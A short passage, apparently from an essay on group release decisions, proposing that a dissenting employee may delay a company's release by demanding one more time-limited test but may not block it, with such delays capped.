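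To deal with this, a company could let an outlier delay a release but not prevent it. Dana could require the company to run one more test, within a fixed time, if she described what the test should look for. In the original example, the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, which all five employees should be willing to accept. The company would also have to limit how often each person could do this, because ten such delays in a row would use up the whole benefit.
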